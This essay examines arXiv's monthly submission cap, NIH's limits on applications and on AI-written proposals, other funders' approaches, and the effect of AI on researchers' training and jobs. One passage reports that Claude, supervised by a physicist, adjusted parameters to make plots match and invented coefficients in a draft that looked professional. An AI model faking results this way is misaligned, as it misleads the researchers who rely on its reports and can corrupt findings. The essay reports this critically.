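Suppose 3,000 arXiv papers a year contain a fabricated reference, and each case takes two hours, including appeals. Pursuing them all would take 6,000 hours, or the full-time work of three or four people. If arXiv pursues one case in twenty, that takes 300 hours, and an author whose paper contains a fabricated reference has a 5% chance of losing access for a year. Checking 50 references at two minutes each takes less than two hours. In a field where colleagues read arXiv every morning, losing access does enough harm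 that most authors would do better to check.

Richardson's worry about weak deterrence therefore seems less serious for researchers with a reputation to protect, but it applies fully to a paper mill that can submit under another name. The endorsement rule makes this harder because an established author must vouch for each new name, although a mill could try to buy endorsements.

Richardson also noted that arXiv's stated mission is to share research quickly and freely, but in computer science a paper on arXiv can confer status. Stricter screening could add to this problem, because the more papers arXiv turns away, the more acceptance looks like a mark of quality and the more an author gains by getting a weak paper through.

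### Two submissions a month

Since 1 October 2026, each person has been able to submit only two papers to arXiv per calendar month. Wen Le's *arXiv's Strictest New Rule* (2026, in Chinese) explains the details:

- The limit covers all subject categories together.
- A paper that moderators reject still uses up one of the two places, because they had to spend time on it.
- A paper that the submitter deletes before arXiv announces it does not count.
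- Only the person who uploads the paper uses up a place. If five people write a paper, the other four keep both of theirs.
- Authors with a conference deadline or a backlog get no exemption, and arXiv advises them to plan ahead.

A separate limit, dating from 2024, allows each submitter three active submissions at a time.

Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, so moderators had to restrain only the few people far above it. Now that authors have AI, nobody knows what a normal rate is. The automated system FARS wrote its 100 papers in 228 hours, and one person would need more than four years to post them under the cap.

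Dietterich said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Other authors' papers could wait days or weeks as a result. arXiv also complained of thin papers on narrow topics and of "salami" papers, in which researchers split one study into several articles. A cap gives those researchers a reason to combine the articles. Splitting a study into three used to produce three publications for little extra effort, but now the third has to wait until the next month and uses up a submission that could have gone to other work.

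arXiv calls the cap a "stopgap" while it improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. The science writer Elise Cutts defends it in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026). She begins with Slowly, an app for pen pals in which a letter takes longer to arrive the further away the recipient lives. The comparison suggests that some delay may be worth having even if moderators could keep up, because people who can send only a little have to consider what is worth sending.

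### Why a cap may not reduce the total

Suppose 1,000 people submit papers to a server in one month. Of these, 950 send one paper each and 50 send ten each, which makes 1,450 papers. If the server caps submissions at two per person, the 50 heavy users can send only 100 papers instead of 500, and the total falls by 28%.

The result changes if the same 1,450 papers come from a different mix of people.

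| Who submits | Papers without a cap | Papers with a cap of two | Papers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 people send one each and 50 send ten each | 1,450 | 1,050 | 400 |
| 1,450 people send one each | 1,450 | 1,450 | 0 |
| 950 people send one each and 250 send two each | 1,450 | 1,450 | 0 |
| 950 people send one each and 50 write ten each, but share the uploading with four co-authors who submit nothing else | 1,450 | 1,450 | 0 |

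Suppose 400 newcomers join the server in the first row and send one paper each. The total returns to 1,450, and the cap has removed none of the growth. If AI mainly helps more people write a paper, the endorsement rule will matter more than the cap.

Boboris reports that submissions per author are rising sharply across open repositories, which is some evidence of heavy users. But the average can also rise because many people submit two papers instead of one, which is still within the limit.

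The total may also be a poor measure of success, since arXiv introduced the cap to save moderators' time. Suppose each paper from the 50 heavy users takes three times as long to assess as an ordinary one, because a moderator has to work out whether it has any substance. In the first row, the cap then removes 28% of the papers but 49% of the moderators' work.

### The first month under the cap

arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October 2026, the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was a record and 4% more than in September. To put the number in proportion, arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* page counted 2,980,812 submissions between August 1991 and March 2026. At October's rate, another half a million would arrive every year.

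Submissions might have risen even more in October without the cap, so the rise doesn't prove that the cap had no effect. At a growth rate of 40% a year, or nearly 3% a month, submissions would have risen from September's total to about 41,500 in October. The actual figure was slightly higher. arXiv announced the cap on the day it took effect, so authors could not have inflated September's count by rushing to submit papers beforehand. There is no sign of a reduction so far, but submissions vary with the academic calendar and one month is very little evidence.

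Better evidence would come from how long papers wait, how many people reach the limit and how many submissions moderators hold for closer review. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier in July that rejection rates had risen, and that the number of held papers had risen even faster. The cap would be working if held papers became less common while total submissions kept rising.

It is also unclear how much of the growth is due to AI. In *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv*, the blogger paulgp looks for an acceleration in several collections of papers and finds far less than claims of a deluge imply. The number of machine learning papers grew by 18% a year both from 2022 to 2024 and from 2024 to 2026. Of the sources he compares, only SSRN shows a clear acceleration.

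That is hard to reconcile with arXiv's own figures. Wen reports that submissions to cs.AI, its artificial intelligence category, grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while submissions to other categories roughly doubled. Researchers may be choosing the AI category for papers they once would have submitted elsewhere, or the two analyses may count different things. Either way, growth seems very uneven, which is one reason to object to a cap that covers everyone.

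### Do moderators now set the pace of science?

Avasthi (2026), an advocate of preprints, published a long criticism of the cap the day after it began. She discloses that she told her grievances to Anthropic's Claude, had it organise them into a post, and then argued with it and revised the draft. She mainly objects that the amount of science entering the record each month now depends on how much moderators can read rather than how much science people do. A researcher whose AI agents run analyses overnight can get from a question to a result in days, and the fastest researchers reach the cap first. Avasthi considers research done this way human science, because people still choose the questions and judge the results.

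The cap is still too high to determine how fast science moves. One person can upload 24 papers a year, and a laboratory of ten can upload 240. Avasthi gives the example of a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work. It could post all three at once if two members shared the uploading, and a lone researcher would have to hold the third only until the next month. That delay would matter little unless a rival was about to publish the same result.

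Her complaint about rejected papers is stronger. A paper that a moderator rejects by mistake uses up half of the author's allowance for that month, whereas one the author deletes before arXiv announces it doesn't count. Avasthi thinks this encourages authors to censor themselves. arXiv replies that moderators also spend time on the papers they reject, which is true. But authors with unusual work have the most to fear, because moderators are most likely to misjudge such work when they look at it quickly. Returning the submission slot to anyone who wins an appeal would remove much of the unfairness and add little work for moderators.

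Avasthi also argues that if a small share of authors causes the problem, arXiv should restrict those authors instead of capping everyone's submissions. arXiv advises co-authors to agree on who will submit, but this works equally well for a paper mill that rotates its names. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) likewise expects large collaborations to have different members submit.

arXiv evidently does not regard sharing the uploading as cheating, since it tells co-authors to coordinate. It could close the gap by counting every author, much as the US National Institutes of Health counts every lead investigator towards its cap on grant applications. But a particle physicist whose name appears on dozens of collaboration papers a year could then post almost nothing of her own.

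arXiv's reply to the charge of unfairness is that moderators' time is limited and the cap shares it out. Before October, Gault reports, each moderator decided whom to slow down. With a uniform limit, nobody has to judge whose work is poor, and no author can accuse a moderator of picking on them. A more precise system would give extra places to people whose recent papers caused no trouble. It would also favour established researchers over newcomers, who already face the endorsement rule.

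### Small results and machine checks

Some of the disagreement is about what a preprint server is for. arXiv asks for work that is "complete, polished, and ready to be shared". Avasthi wants researchers to post a single figure with its data, a failed analysis or a small change to a method, because any of these might help another laboratory long before a finished paper appears. She thinks it is a journal's job to decide what is significant enough to share.

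Sharing failures could improve accuracy, because readers would see the analyses that failed as well as the one that worked. But a moderator may need almost as long to assess a fragment of a study as a full paper, and a negative result from hasty work can also mislead readers. A data repository linked to the eventual paper might be a better place for most fragments.

Avasthi would rather arXiv "fight fire with fire" by using AI to handle the papers that AI helps to write. She proposes that authors attach materials from their work, such as raw data, code, laboratory protocols and a record of what AI tools did. Papers with these materials would go through quickly, while the rest would wait for a closer look. Software could also check whether a paper's statistics follow from the deposited data.

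This would reward good habits and deal with many of the worst papers, which have no underlying research. But an invented dataset passes the statistical test, because the author calculated the statistics from it. Theoretical physicists and mathematicians, who have used arXiv for decades, may also have little raw data to attach.

Sigurðsson had in effect replied to this proposal in July, when he told CERN Courier that the difficulty was testing possible tools and building them into a system that runs every day, not a lack of tools. The tools also soon become less useful, because AI models improve and users adapt to whatever arXiv does.

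Both sides therefore want better tools but disagree about who should bear the burden until arXiv has them. Avasthi points out that arXiv has promised to monitor and adjust the cap but has given no criteria for lifting it. This may be her best argument, because temporary rules tend to last when nobody has said what would end them. arXiv could easily name a condition, such as a maximum waiting time for papers that need no special attention.

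### Papers that go elsewhere

An author who has reached arXiv's limit of two submissions a month can post the next paper on another site, so the cap limits arXiv's workload but not the total number of papers. An independent researcher used Zenodo, a general repository, to publish an open letter objecting to arXiv's endorsement rule. OpenAI put its 722 mathematical manuscripts in its own code repository. A single submitter would have needed about thirty years to post them on arXiv under the cap.

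arXiv's cap can therefore affect other servers. Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* that the cap has intensified a wider debate about protecting the scientific literature from low-quality AI output. Zhao and colleagues estimate that SSRN already had a higher rate of fabricated references than arXiv in 2025. If authors take their papers over the cap to servers with fewer moderators, arXiv's volunteers will have less to read, but the same papers will reach readers with less screening.

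Preprint servers could prevent this by agreeing on a joint limit, but they would need a reliable way to recognise the same author on every site. A researcher who reached the limit would also have no comparable place to post. That would make Avasthi's objection much harder to answer, because the moderators' capacity would then restrict how much science people could share.

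## Why do funders cap applications and demand human ideas?

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the largest public funder of biomedical research in the world, so medical researchers in the United States cannot take a grant application elsewhere as easily as authors can take a paper that exceeds arXiv's cap. In July 2025, NIH announced two rules in notice NOT-OD-25-132. A principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project and answers to the funder for it, may submit at most six applications a year. NIH will also not consider an application that is "substantially developed by AI" or contains sections that are.

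The rules apply to applications due on or after 25 September 2025. In March 2026, NIH (2026) added both to its Grants Policy Statement, which sets the terms of its awards.

### Six applications a year

NIH (2025) cites evidence that AI tools enabled principal investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round, though it does not report how many people did so. It argues that this unfairly strains the review process. Three reviewers critique each application, so 40 applications require 120 critiques. If each critique takes five hours, one applicant would take up 600 hours of other scientists' time, which is hard to defend even if all 40 ideas are good.

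In 2024 only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly*. NIH offers the figure as reassurance, but it also means that the cap cannot save much work at present. If 60,000 people sent NIH 100,000 applications a year, and 1.3% of them (780 people) sent ten each, holding those 780 to six would remove 3,120 applications, or about 3% of the total.

The cap makes more sense as a precaution against a surge in applications. If AI led a tenth of those 60,000 people to submit twelve applications each, that would add up to 72,000 applications, and a limit of six per person would halve that.

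New applications, renewals, revisions and resubmissions all count toward the cap, so a researcher who improves and resubmits a rejected proposal uses another place. The notice exempts training grants and conference grants. Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026), which relays NIH's answers to common questions, adds loan repayment and research education programmes to these exemptions. Supplements to an existing grant don't count either. An application counts once it passes an administrative check, even if it is withdrawn after peer review.

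When several principal investigators apply together, the application counts against each one's limit of six. Three researchers could apply to lead 18 projects separately but only six together. Critics interviewed by the magazine *Science* said that the policy would "squash collaborations like bugs", a complaint that Minding the Campus' *NIH's New Rules Try to Curb Tech Abuses* (2025) quotes mockingly. The critics exaggerate, because NIH sets no limit for co-investigators, mentors and other senior staff. University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* (2025) notes that even the leader of a component within a large grant is exempt unless the application also names that person as a principal investigator. A team can still work together if it names only one principal investigator, but the other members lose formal credit for leading the work.

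NIH's method is harder to get around than arXiv's, which counts a paper only against its uploader. A laboratory head could still put a junior colleague's name on a seventh application, but that colleague would be responsible for the grant.

### Record applications under the cap

About a year after the cap began, NIH had more applications than ever. It reviewed a record 33,640 for its May 2026 round. For the January 2027 round, it already had more than 35,000 before the small-business deadlines, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). Review committees normally discuss about half of their applications, but NIH has cut this to between 30% and 35%. Applications in the middle third can still be funded without discussion.

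The cap evidently has not solved the shortage of reviewers' time. NIH does not say why applications rose, and AI is only one possible cause. AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) shows that the number of awards fell in fiscal 2025 and again in 2026. The scientist who blogs as DrugMonkey puts the success rate at about 13% in fiscal 2025, down from around 20%. In *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), he attributes much of the fall to NIH's multi-year funding scheme, which pays for several years of a grant at once and so leaves less money for new ones. Scientists whose good proposals miss out resubmit them the following year.

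A lower success rate gives researchers a reason to apply more often. If each application has an independent 20% chance, six applications give a researcher a 74% chance of at least one grant. At 13%, six give only a 57% chance, and it takes ten to get back to about 75%. NIH has limited applications just as researchers need to submit more of them. This may most hurt researchers whose laboratories will close without a grant, even if they have not used AI.

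The January 2027 round may also be unusually large because it opens a new counting year. Anyone who had used up six places by May 2026 could apply again from 25 May.

### Whose ideas and whose words?

NIH's second rule rests on the view, explained in a set of reminders (NIH, 2026), that an application is the original idea of the institution and its research team. Applicants may use AI to edit, polish and reduce paperwork. But neither the notice nor the reminders define "substantially developed", and an AI system can supply the idea, the wording or both.

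| Source of the idea | Source of the text | Original by NIH's reasoning? | Would an AI detector flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Applicant | Yes | Rarely |
| Applicant | AI | Arguably | Probably |
| AI | Applicant | No | Rarely |
| AI | AI | No | Probably |

Suppose a cell biologist dictates two years of unpublished results and a detailed plan, and a language model turns them into a twelve-page proposal. A colleague asks the same model for ten hypotheses, picks one and writes it up by hand. NIH says it will keep using the latest technology to detect AI-generated content, but detectors analyze only wording, and not always correctly. They would probably flag the first biologist, who had the idea, and miss the colleague, who came closer to borrowing one.

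The ban on AI-written sections is also too broad. Read literally, it would disqualify an application because a model wrote the description of the laboratory's freezers, where nobody looks for original ideas. NIH presumably would not enforce it that way, since it allows AI for administrative work, but applicants can't be sure.

NIH also wants applicants to describe clearly how they used AI in developing an application. This is good advice in general, but an honest applicant could give NIH evidence for rejecting her. The biologist discussed earlier who told a journal that she had used an AI agent risked lowering her chance of acceptance by a few percentage points, while the first biologist above risks losing the whole application under NIH's rule.

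If NIH detects AI after making an award, it can refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases. It can also disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or terminate the grant. These penalties are severe, even though the rule has no clear threshold for a violation.

Misconduct would be hard to establish from AI use alone. NIH says that researchers may commit misconduct when they use AI "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in ways that depart from accepted practice. Misconduct generally covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and a sound proposal that a model drafted from the applicant's own notes may involve none of these. The reminders therefore focus on what an investigator could check, such as copied text, references to papers that don't exist, and AI-generated data passed off as measurements, all of which would be wrong even if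 a person had produced them without AI. To show that AI "substantially developed" an otherwise good application, an investigator would probably need early drafts, chat records or a confession.

### A signature at the university

Universities submit applications on their researchers' behalf, so they have had to turn NIH's phrase into a procedure. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) requires principal investigators to certify that an application presents "my own original ideas" and that AI did not substantially develop the application or any section of it, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* (2026).

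Requiring a signature makes people think about the rule and prevents them from later claiming they had never heard of it. It also moves the risk onto the investigator without specifying which uses of AI are allowed. This may make a careful researcher hesitate to sign after using a model to restructure two pages, though careless researchers will still sign without reading.

UCSF's wording is stricter than NIH's in one respect, because NIH expects the idea to come from the research team, whereas UCSF's form says "my own". Read literally, the form could not be truthfully signed by a principal investigator whose postdoctoral researcher thought of the best experiment. Nobody is likely to enforce that reading, but it shows that a test of individual originality fits laboratory science poorly, with or without AI.

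Other universities have been less formal. The University of Washington's *NIH FAQs* recommends "limited use of AI" and refers researchers to their own school or department. Two applicants who used AI in the same way could therefore get different advice on whether they had followed the same federal rule.

### Do AI-assisted applications win more grants?

The best evidence on AI in grant applications comes from *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The team obtained confidential applications from two large American research universities, about 4,100 to NIH and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across most of the other sciences. These include rejected applications, which outsiders rarely see. The team also analysed the public abstracts of 74,000 NIH and 57,000 NSF awards. All the projects had start dates between 2021 and 2025.

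The team used word frequencies to estimate how much of each abstract AI had modified, much as He and Bu did for journal papers. The team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2021 and compared the vocabulary of the two versions. Abstracts for projects starting from 2023 fell into two groups. One showed almost no sign of AI, and in the other AI had modified roughly 10% to 15% of the text.

The team also measured how distinctive each project was. Software converted every abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated its average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before. The team ranked the abstracts from 0 to 100. In the main analysis, they compared applications from the same investigator, so that differences in talent or reputation would not distort the result.

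The table shows what changed between an abstract with fairly low AI use (the 25th percentile) and one with fairly high use (the 75th).

| Outcome | NIH | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning the grant | About 4 percentage points higher | No significant difference |
| Distinctiveness rank of funded projects | About 4 points lower | About 5 points lower |
| Publications from the grant so far | About 5% more | No significant difference |
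| Highly cited publications so far | No significant difference | No significant difference |

If a typical application has a 20% chance of being funded, four percentage points would raise that chance by a fifth. But the advantage at NIH is statistically significant only when the team compares applications from the same investigator. In simpler comparisons across all NIH applications, those with more AI text did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

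The loss of distinctiveness is small, moving a project from the middle of the ranking to about the 46th percentile. It also depends on the method, as the effect was no longer significant when the team modelled AI writing with Google's Gemini instead of GPT-3.5. They suspect Gemini is a poor match for the ChatGPT versions applicants were using at the time.

Polished wording alone does not seem to explain the convergence. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the 2021 abstracts without changing their scientific content, their distinctiveness barely changed. The two main remaining explanations are that AI steers people towards familiar projects, or that people use AI more when they already have a familiar project to write up. Qian and colleagues cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data, and they describe their results as correlations.

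They also don't know why NIH's reviewers might prefer these applications. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026), Qian suggests that reviewers may reward incremental projects that are sure to produce papers, and that AI helps applicants write proposals that fit this pattern.

### Does the study support NIH's rule?

The study gives NIH a different reason to worry about AI from the one in its policy. NIH asks whether an idea came from the applicants, while Qian and colleagues measured how far proposed ideas were from recently funded work. An idea's source doesn't determine that distance, since a person can write a conventional proposal without help and an AI system could suggest an unusual one.

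Most of the AI use in the study also looks too light for NIH to prohibit. An applicant who has a model rewrite a tenth of an abstract is probably within the limited help NIH allows. Qian and colleagues disclosed that they used GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to improve the language of their paper.

If NIH wants more adventurous research, it would do better to change what its reviewers reward, because that would affect every applicant, including those who have learned to write safe proposals without AI. It also isn't obvious that a funder should always prefer distinctive projects. A hypothesis close to earlier successes is probably more likely to be true, so a conventional portfolio may yield a larger share of accurate findings but miss the rare important one.

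The study cannot show whether the policy works, because nearly all the applications predate it. The study also has no bearing on the cap, since an AI-assisted proposal takes up reviewers' time whether or not it is original.

### How other funders handle AI

Qian and colleagues report that NSF holds investigators accountable for accuracy and originality and encourages them to disclose their use of generative AI. It does not refuse AI-written applications. NSF's definition of misconduct, which NIH quotes in its reminders, includes fabrication, falsification and plagiarism committed "through the use or assistance of other persons, entities, or tools". Both cell biologists above could apply to NSF, provided their proposals were accurate and did not copy anyone's work.

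European funders have taken a similar approach. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, decided in 2024 that applicants could use generative AI if they took responsibility for the result. The European Research Council's governing body acknowledged in 2023 that researchers were already using AI to brainstorm, translate and summarise, and said applicants remained fully responsible as authors. The European Commission, in its living guidelines, advises funders to ask applicants to be open about substantial AI use.

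This approach avoids having to define "substantially developed" as grounds for refusal, and it lets a second-language applicant get a full draft from a model. But it doesn't stop one person from sending 40 polished proposals. A funder can limit applications without taking any position on AI, as the European Research Council did before ChatGPT existed. It evaluates only one main grant proposal per applicant in each year's competitions, and applicants whose proposals score badly may have to wait before trying again.

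A waiting period mainly restricts the people who cause the most wasted work. Someone who submits careless AI-generated proposals would soon have to stop, while a productive laboratory with high scores could continue. But reviewers sometimes give low scores to unusual ideas, and the penalty for a misjudged proposal would last a year or more.

### Governments also pay for AI-driven science

NIH praises AI's contribution to biomedicine in the same reminders that restrict AI-written applications, and says it has invited proposals that use AI tools. NIH (2026) now has a notice on its website that federal agencies are replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" under a presidential order.

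The US government's largest commitment is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. His order directs the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines federal scientific data, its national laboratories' supercomputers and AI agents that can test hypotheses. The following month the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

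A government can consistently limit the use of AI in grant applications while funding research that uses it. Reviewers use an application partly to judge whether a team understands the problem well enough to spend several million dollars on it, and they learn less about the team if a model wrote the proposal. Once the project begins, the laboratory can check an AI system's suggestions by experiment. Bad suggestions waste the laboratory's own time, whereas a bad application wastes the time of reviewers who had no say in whether to use AI.

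This argument justifies the cap and asking applicants to explain their plans in person, but it doesn't justify disqualifying an idea because it came from AI. Suppose a government programme pays a laboratory to have an AI system search 10,000 proteins for drug targets, and the system finds a promising one that nobody had considered. The laboratory confirms the result and applies to NIH for money to study it. The central idea came from the AI system, so on a literal reading of its policy NIH could refuse to consider the application, even though another part of the government paid for the discovery.

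NIH would probably find a way to accept such a proposal, perhaps by treating the laboratory's confirmation as the original contribution. A simpler rule would require the named investigators to be able to explain and defend the idea, and to say where it came from. Interviewing every applicant would take too long, but NIH could interview only those close to winning an award.

### Alternatives to a cap

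Some funders use a lottery to choose among good proposals. The British Academy has awarded small grants this way since 2022, after reviewers remove the proposals below its standard. Reviewers are better at recognising a weak proposal than at ranking excellent ones. DrugMonkey reports that NIH used to fund nearly every proposal in roughly the top 9 percent but now does so only for the top 4 percent, and that many proposals just below the line receive nothing. A lottery among them would be quicker and arguably fairer than asking committees or officials to choose.

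A lottery would not replace a cap, though. If AI lets an applicant write ten proposals that clear the standard, each one is another chance to be funded, so a lottery makes mass applications more rewarding unless the funder also limits entries.

Funding people instead of projects deals with the problem more directly. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, supports its investigators for seven years at a time and lets them change direction. A researcher with that support has much less reason to write six proposals a year, and a model's help with the text matters less when the funder judges a body of work.

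Choosing people would put newcomers at a disadvantage, because they have little work to show. The average first-time leader of a major NIH grant was already 42 in fiscal 2025, up from 38 in 1995, according to *NIH Awards Record 1,648 Early-Career Investigator Grants, Launches Generation Discovery* (2026). AI also makes a long publication list easier to produce, so a funder that chose people would have to read a few of each applicant's papers closely instead of counting publications.

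NIH could also limit how many research project grants an investigator can hold at once, a proposal it discusses in *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026). This would give well-funded laboratories less reason to keep applying and leave more money for everyone else. Unlike the limit of six applications, this cap would not count failed applications from researchers who have no grants.

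## Should rules protect the jobs and training of researchers?

A research grant pays for results and for the people who produce them, many of whom are students learning to do research. If an AI system can produce the same results for less money, the university has to decide whether employing and training researchers is also a goal.

### What universities are for

On one view, universities exist to produce knowledge. A patient waiting for a drug doesn't care who analysed the data, and a salary spent on work that software does better could have paid for another experiment. Anyone who holds this view should welcome a tool that produces more accurate findings, even if it leaves researchers with less to do.

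On the other view, universities also train people, certify their expertise and reward merit, all of which depends on people having done the work themselves. Employers use a doctorate to judge what its holder can do, and hiring committees use a candidate's past papers to predict future ones. Lemire (2026) argues in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine* that AI lets someone who is not a high-level mathematician produce the equivalent of a good doctoral thesis in a few weeks. This is good for anyone who only wants theorems, but a university can no longer take a good thesis as proof that its author is a mathematician.

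### Why do astrophysics at all?

In September 2025, a guest speaker at New York University told an audience of mostly graduate students that nobody needed graduate students any more. As he spoke, he was running Denario, the system of research agents, and its finished papers appeared on the screen behind him. *The Last Astronomers* (Sokol, 2026) recounts that one of the students, Matthew Daunt, told the astrophysicist David Hogg "I'm not cattle" in a meeting straight after the talk.

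The incident led Hogg (2026), in *Why do we do astrophysics?*, to set out why people should go on doing the work themselves. His argument has four steps:

1. Astrophysics has no "clinical value", by which Hogg means any practical use that depends on its results. No treatment or policy would change if the universe turned out to be 13.79 billion years old instead of 13.77 billion. He makes an exception for the search for asteroids that might hit the Earth.
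2. People are the ends of research and never merely its means, a principle Hogg takes from Immanuel Kant. A supervisor should give a student a task because the student will benefit from doing it.
3. Astrophysicists want to do astrophysics more than they want its answers. Someone who only wanted answers could get them faster by starting a hedge fund and paying a whole institute to find them.
4. Nobody becomes an astrophysicist by reading. Students have to measure or interpret something new and write it up.

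If AI systems take over the work, people will get answers that nobody urgently needs and lose the activity that made the field worthwhile.

The hedge-fund step is the weakest part of the argument. Few people who are good at physics could also make a fortune in finance, and a scientist can want both to know the age of the universe and to be the one who measures it. But the conclusion doesn't depend on this step. If the results can wait and the people matter more, a supervisor has no good reason to sacrifice a student's development to finish a paper sooner.

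Hogg's argument rests mainly on the principle about people, which also counts against some practices that don't involve AI. He admits that the standard grant proposal might be unethical, because it promises a funder results that students will have to deliver. He also holds that astrophysicists must spend public money efficiently, and concedes that they cannot simply ignore a cheaper method.

Part of Hogg's argument should persuade even people who value universities only for what they produce. Most astrophysics students leave for technology, finance or engineering, and Hogg reports that Germany's Max Planck Society supports the field explicitly because it trains technical workers. A university that replaced its students with AI agents might publish more papers, but it would stop training these workers.

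### "Let-them-cook" and "ban-and-punish"

Hogg rejects two extreme policies. Under the first, "let-them-cook", astrophysicists would encourage AI systems to devise, run and write up projects, and would mostly read the results. He grants that this would produce new knowledge cheaply and still satisfy the public's love of astronomy.

He objects that people would lose the activity itself and could not work alongside such systems. He estimates that an AI system could eventually finish a project about 100,000 times faster than a capable human team, and that American astronomers control enough computing power to run about 10,000 copies at once. Together, the copies would write papers at a billion times one person's rate. Astrophysicists have a duty to check and cite relevant work, so they would have time for little else.

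The estimate is very rough, and Hogg accepts that there may not be a billion good ideas a year. But even if his estimate is a million times too high, the machines would still write as much as a thousand astrophysicists, and Sokol says there are only a few thousand in the whole profession.

Under "ban-and-punish", researchers could use AI only for menial tasks and would face penalties for anything more, so people would still do the substantive work. Hogg objects that enforcement would take up much of the community's time, as AI text became harder to detect and detectors were improved in response. He also thinks a ban would violate academic freedom, which he believes students have too, and would make people work more slowly at the public's expense. Karamanis (2026), in *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us*, adds that junior researchers would suffer most, because tenured professors would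 quietly use AI at home.

Hogg does not claim to have found a workable policy between the two, but he passes on a colleague's rule of thumb that researchers should use a language model only as they would use a colleague who is not a co-author. They might ask such a colleague to help find a paper or speed up code, but not to write their introduction. This rule resembles the co-authorship test at the *European Journal of International Law*, with the advantage that researchers can apply it to themselves before they start.

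### Would it be better to know?

Cecilia Garraffo, who leads an AI group at the Center for Astrophysics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, told Sokol that she loves "to chase the truth". If a tool gets there faster, she thinks astronomers should use it, and she finds it "very narcissistic" to hold back answers so that people can feel they discovered them. Her reply works well against the hedge-fund step of the argument, since she is an astrophysicist who does care about the answers. It works less well against the claim about students, because a teacher who holds back solutions so that students learn to solve problems isn't doing it out of vanity.

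The Cambridge cosmologist Hiranya Peiris gives a different reply in *Large language models are not the problem* (2026), which argues that professors were using students as labour long before chatbots. The number of doctoral places has grown dramatically over nearly three decades, while the number of permanent posts has not. A professor with a large grant can produce more papers by recruiting many students, but cannot give each of them much attention, so the students learn to carry out projects without learning to choose them.

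Peiris identifies a real weakness in any rule that protects jobs, because a student can keep a post without learning anything there. But she goes too far when she says that work was not scientific enough to begin with if a model with no understanding of physics can replicate it. By that standard, a good proof would stop being good mathematics as soon as a model could produce it. She also accepts that some skills come only from doing routine work, which is the work AI takes over first.

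Karamanis, a cosmologist at Berkeley, uses two invented students to explain why the routine work matters. Alice spends a year fixing her own code and misreading papers until she understands them. Bob has an agent do this work for him. Each publishes one solid paper, and their supervisor cannot see a difference between them in weekly meetings, but Bob is still a beginner without the agent.

Karamanis argues that Bob needs to be able to check the agent's work even if he will always have it, and cites an experiment by the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz. Schwartz supervised Claude through a theoretical calculation and got a publishable paper in two weeks instead of about a year. The first draft looked professional, but Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match and had invented coefficients. Schwartz noticed because he had done similar calculations by hand for decades, and Bob, who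 lacks that experience, would not have. The example applies less to mathematics, where Lean can catch a false step, but most sciences have no equivalent.

### Does the argument hold for medicine?

Hogg says there "might be room for debate" in a science with clinical value. Suppose a new drug will save 1,000 lives a year, and an AI agent can shorten the analysis that comes before its final trial by six months. If the laboratory waits for a student to do the analysis, 500 people die whom the drug would have saved. No supervisor could justify that delay by what the student learned. The principle that people are ends doesn't justify it either, because it covers patients as well as students.

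The example assumes that the analysis was delaying the drug. If the hospital could not start the trial until the following year anyway, the faster analysis would save nobody. Much medical research is also a long way from being used to treat patients. Hogg contrasts biologists who study how a cell's internal skeleton moves it with those who develop cancer therapies. The first group can let a student take a year over an analysis without delaying a treatment.

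Even in the urgent case, the laboratory can help the patients and still train the student. The agent can do the analysis now, and the student can repeat it by hand while the trial goes ahead. The laboratory has to pay the student's salary, but no patients die because of a delay. The training may also save lives, because an invented coefficient in a drug study can harm patients, and someone has to be able to spot it. The case for keeping AI out of the work is therefore weaker in medicine than in astrophysics, but the case for paying people to learn the work is at least as strong.

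### Is AI already taking researchers' jobs?

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers' accounts of what they see or expect. Nature's *AI is threatening science jobs. Which ones are most at risk* draws on interviews with more than four dozen researchers who use AI. Many of them said that it was already reducing demand for people who write research code or do basic data analysis, tasks that often fall to students and postdoctoral researchers (postdocs). The engineer Xuanhe Zhao of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) said of some basic modelling jobs, "It's happening now." Zhao and the others may well be right about their own laboratories, but interviews with AI users cannot show how many jobs have been lost.

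Laboratory work seems safer. Liu Xia (2026), a reporter for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, writes that automated laboratories still cannot manage many delicate tasks. She also describes a University of Virginia study of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The study found that scientists continued to use slow, labour-intensive imaging after the system's release because many proteins remained too hard for it.

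The long-running *Harbingers* project interviewed more than 60 early-career researchers in six countries in 2025, and *Do early career researchers consider AI as an opportunity or a threat?* (2026) reports that they saw both benefits and risks in AI. The interviewers never asked directly about job security, so the answers show what people chose to bring up. Young mathematicians seem more pessimistic, with 70% reconsidering an academic career, according to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*. Hale (2026), in *A growing number of scientists, engineers and tech workers have seen colleagues leave*, reports on people whose co-workers left after AI changed their work. A laboratory loses a scientist whether AI replaces them or makes the job so unpleasant that they quit.

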